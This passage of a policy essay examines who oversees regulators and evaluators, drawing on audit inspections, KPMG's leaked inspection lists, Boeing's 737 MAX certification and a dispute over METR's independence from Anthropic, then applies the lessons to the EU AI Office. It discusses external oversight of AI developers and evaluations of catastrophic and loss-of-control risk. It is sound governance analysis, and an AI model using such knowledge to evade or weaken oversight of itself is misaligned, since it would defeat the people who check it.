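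The most serious category of finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors found this in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the American practices of the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can approve accurate accounts without doing the work properly, so these figures don't show how many accounts were wrong. Inspectors also look for risky audits, which means the rates don't describe audits in general. Still, even the biggest firms fell short in a fifth of inspected audits more than twenty years after Enron, which is a reason not to rely on an auditor's reputation.

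There is some evidence that inspection helps. For years, several foreign governments refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The possibility of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to report bad news, though the countries may have differed in other ways.

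The board's own staff also needed oversight. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and used them to improve its files. The lists came from current and former board employees, one of whom, according to the SEC, was seeking a job at KPMG at the time. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI regulator could face the same problem, because developers can offer its technical staff far higher salaries. The regulator should keep secret which records it plans to inspect, even from most of its own employees, and require staff to report any approach about a job.

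Political control is another weakness, because elected politicians who can correct an oversight body can also weaken it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC could remove the board's members without proving misconduct. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members in January 2026, and cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%, but the inspections survived.

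### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of its certification work. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. These employees acted on the government's behalf, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, automatic software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 blamed engineering mistakes, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

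The committee found that Boeing had known since 2012 that a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly. The pilot had described the result as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this but didn't tell the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

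More FAA staff would not have solved everything. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. A developer can therefore weaken oversight by influencing the regulator's managers, as well as through its own employees. Managers at an AI regulator who overrule a technical finding should have to record their reasons where outside auditors can read them.

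Liability followed slowly. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors brought to trial, a former chief technical pilot.

In 2019, the FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In December 2020, Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it. The FAA now approves the individual company employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. It must review the assumptions behind safety-critical designs before it delegates certain findings about them, and Boeing faces penalties if its managers interfere with the employees' work.

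These changes did not end the problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had removed it and not replaced four bolts. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so nothing prompted later inspectors to check. The missing entry in the invented test register would be just as easy to overlook. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in the FAA's subsequent audit, according to *The New York Times*. About seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel required by Congress made 53 recommendations and found that Boeing's delegation system still allowed opportunities for retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume some final inspections, alternating weeks with the agency.

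AI developers do even more of their own checking than Boeing did, and their evaluators don't formally act for a regulator. A public authority that relies on their test results should be able to question the testers directly and survey them anonymously about pressure. The answers should go to the authority instead of the employer.

### The dispute over METR

No public board inspects AI evaluators as the accounting board inspects auditors. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research supports an evaluation industry modelled on larger, well-established ones. But for now, outsiders argue about evaluators' independence mainly in essays and news articles. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how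 to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research.

The most direct attack on METR came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei had named it as an example of the outside evaluators that developers should admit. Gyges answered that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, for reasons that fall into four groups:

- **Social ties.** METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.
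- **Money.** METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which the foundation Coefficient Giving had funded. That foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there and is married to its president.
- **Staff.** METR had about 35 employees, and Anthropic had thousands.
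- **Authority.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's rules address part of the objection about money. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses any made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This is stricter than Transluce's policy, which is to accept such donations and publish the percentages. But METR's rule, as its website words it, doesn't mention investors or former employees, so it wouldn't block money routed through RAND. Gyges suspects that the foundation always intended the money for METR, but admits there is no proof.

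METR could probably survive without the free model use. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months (METR, *Updates*). At $400,000 a year for each of 35 employees, that would cover about five years. But donations can't replace access to unreleased models, so METR depends more on developers than its accounts suggest.

The best evidence in METR's favour is its public criticism of Anthropic. In its May 2026 review, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It also told readers to prefer its original review to the version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In November,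 METR added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have published these reviews. But in both, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed low risk. METR may well have been right, but the reviews don't show what it would do if it thought a profitable model was too dangerous to release. METR would then be under much greater pressure, and Anthropic would have more reason to end the arrangement.

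Gyges's objection about staff has become somewhat weaker. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and the November assessment showed that a small team can do a useful review of one subject, though it couldn't watch everything Anthropic does. METR largely agrees with Gyges about authority, and has warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to rely on it for formal oversight. So METR is a credible investigator but can't stand in for a regulator.

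The objection about social ties is the hardest to settle, because outsiders can't see them. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. However, the Forum's checklist, which METR has used, doesn't cover recent jobs. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a report on OpenAI and other developers. The report's completed checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could easily ask their own report authors the same question.

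METR's secrecy makes outside checks harder. Under its confidentiality policy (METR, 2026), METR can restrict information about its funding and its relationships with developers, and staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. METR would get no access without these rules, which protect developers' secrets, but they also prevent its staff from explaining why an evaluation was milder than readers expected.

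Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This seems like a good, cheap idea. The firm wouldn't need to understand AI or see any developer's secrets. It could interview staff in confidence about friendships, past jobs and job offers, then publish how many had a conflict and whether METR had kept them away from the relevant work. But METR would be choosing and paying its own reviewer, which is the problem it exists to solve for developers, so a funder or the Forum should appoint the firm instead.

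### To whom the AI Office answers

The AI Office has more power over developers than any of these reviewers. It also pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI, which gives METR income from outside the industry but makes it a less convincing critic of the office. The office's main overseers are other EU institutions. The office has no legal personality, so the Commission takes its formal decisions and answers for them.

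Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission in writing, summon officials to committee hearings and refuse to approve how the Commission spent its budget. They can also dismiss the entire Commission, but that takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. A motion to do so failed in July 2025 by 175 votes to 360. Parliament is unlikely to dismiss the Commission over a breach that the AI Office missed.

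A developer can ask the EU courts to annul a decision, normally within about two months, and to review a fine. This protects developers well, but the process can be slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and litigation over the fine lasted until 2024. Other people have much less protection because they usually have to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. A safety group would struggle to challenge a decision not to investigate.

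Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, such as unreasonable delay or an unjustified refusal to release a document. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files, but can't overturn its decisions or order it to act.

The **European Court of Auditors** examines whether EU bodies spend money lawfully and effectively. In 2024 it criticised how the Commission had coordinated and monitored investment in AI. It could study whether the AI Office puts its inspectors in the right places, but it doesn't decide whether a particular model is safe.

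All four could easily miss a small mistake. Suppose the AI Office asks the 1,500-person developer for its test records after release, overlooks the missing test and closes the file. The developer has no reason to sue. A member of Parliament could ask how many files the office has closed, but wouldn't know that this one contained an error. The Ombudsman would need a complaint or some other reason to look, and would then probably examine the procedure without recalculating the trigger points. To catch such mistakes, a second team or members of the Scientific Panel could recheck a random 20% of closed files.

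Outsiders can't check the AI Office's work themselves. The Commission has not published companies' answers to its August requests for information. Developers' Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office are also confidential, except for anything the developers choose to publish. Anyone can request documents under the EU's transparency law, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

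The AI Office could publish more without revealing secrets. Each year it could publish how many incident reports it received, how many models it evaluated, how many files it closed without action, and the average time each took. It could also publish how often a second check changed the result. Under the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the office has enough powers and resources. The Commission will write that evaluation itself and send it to Parliament and the member states.
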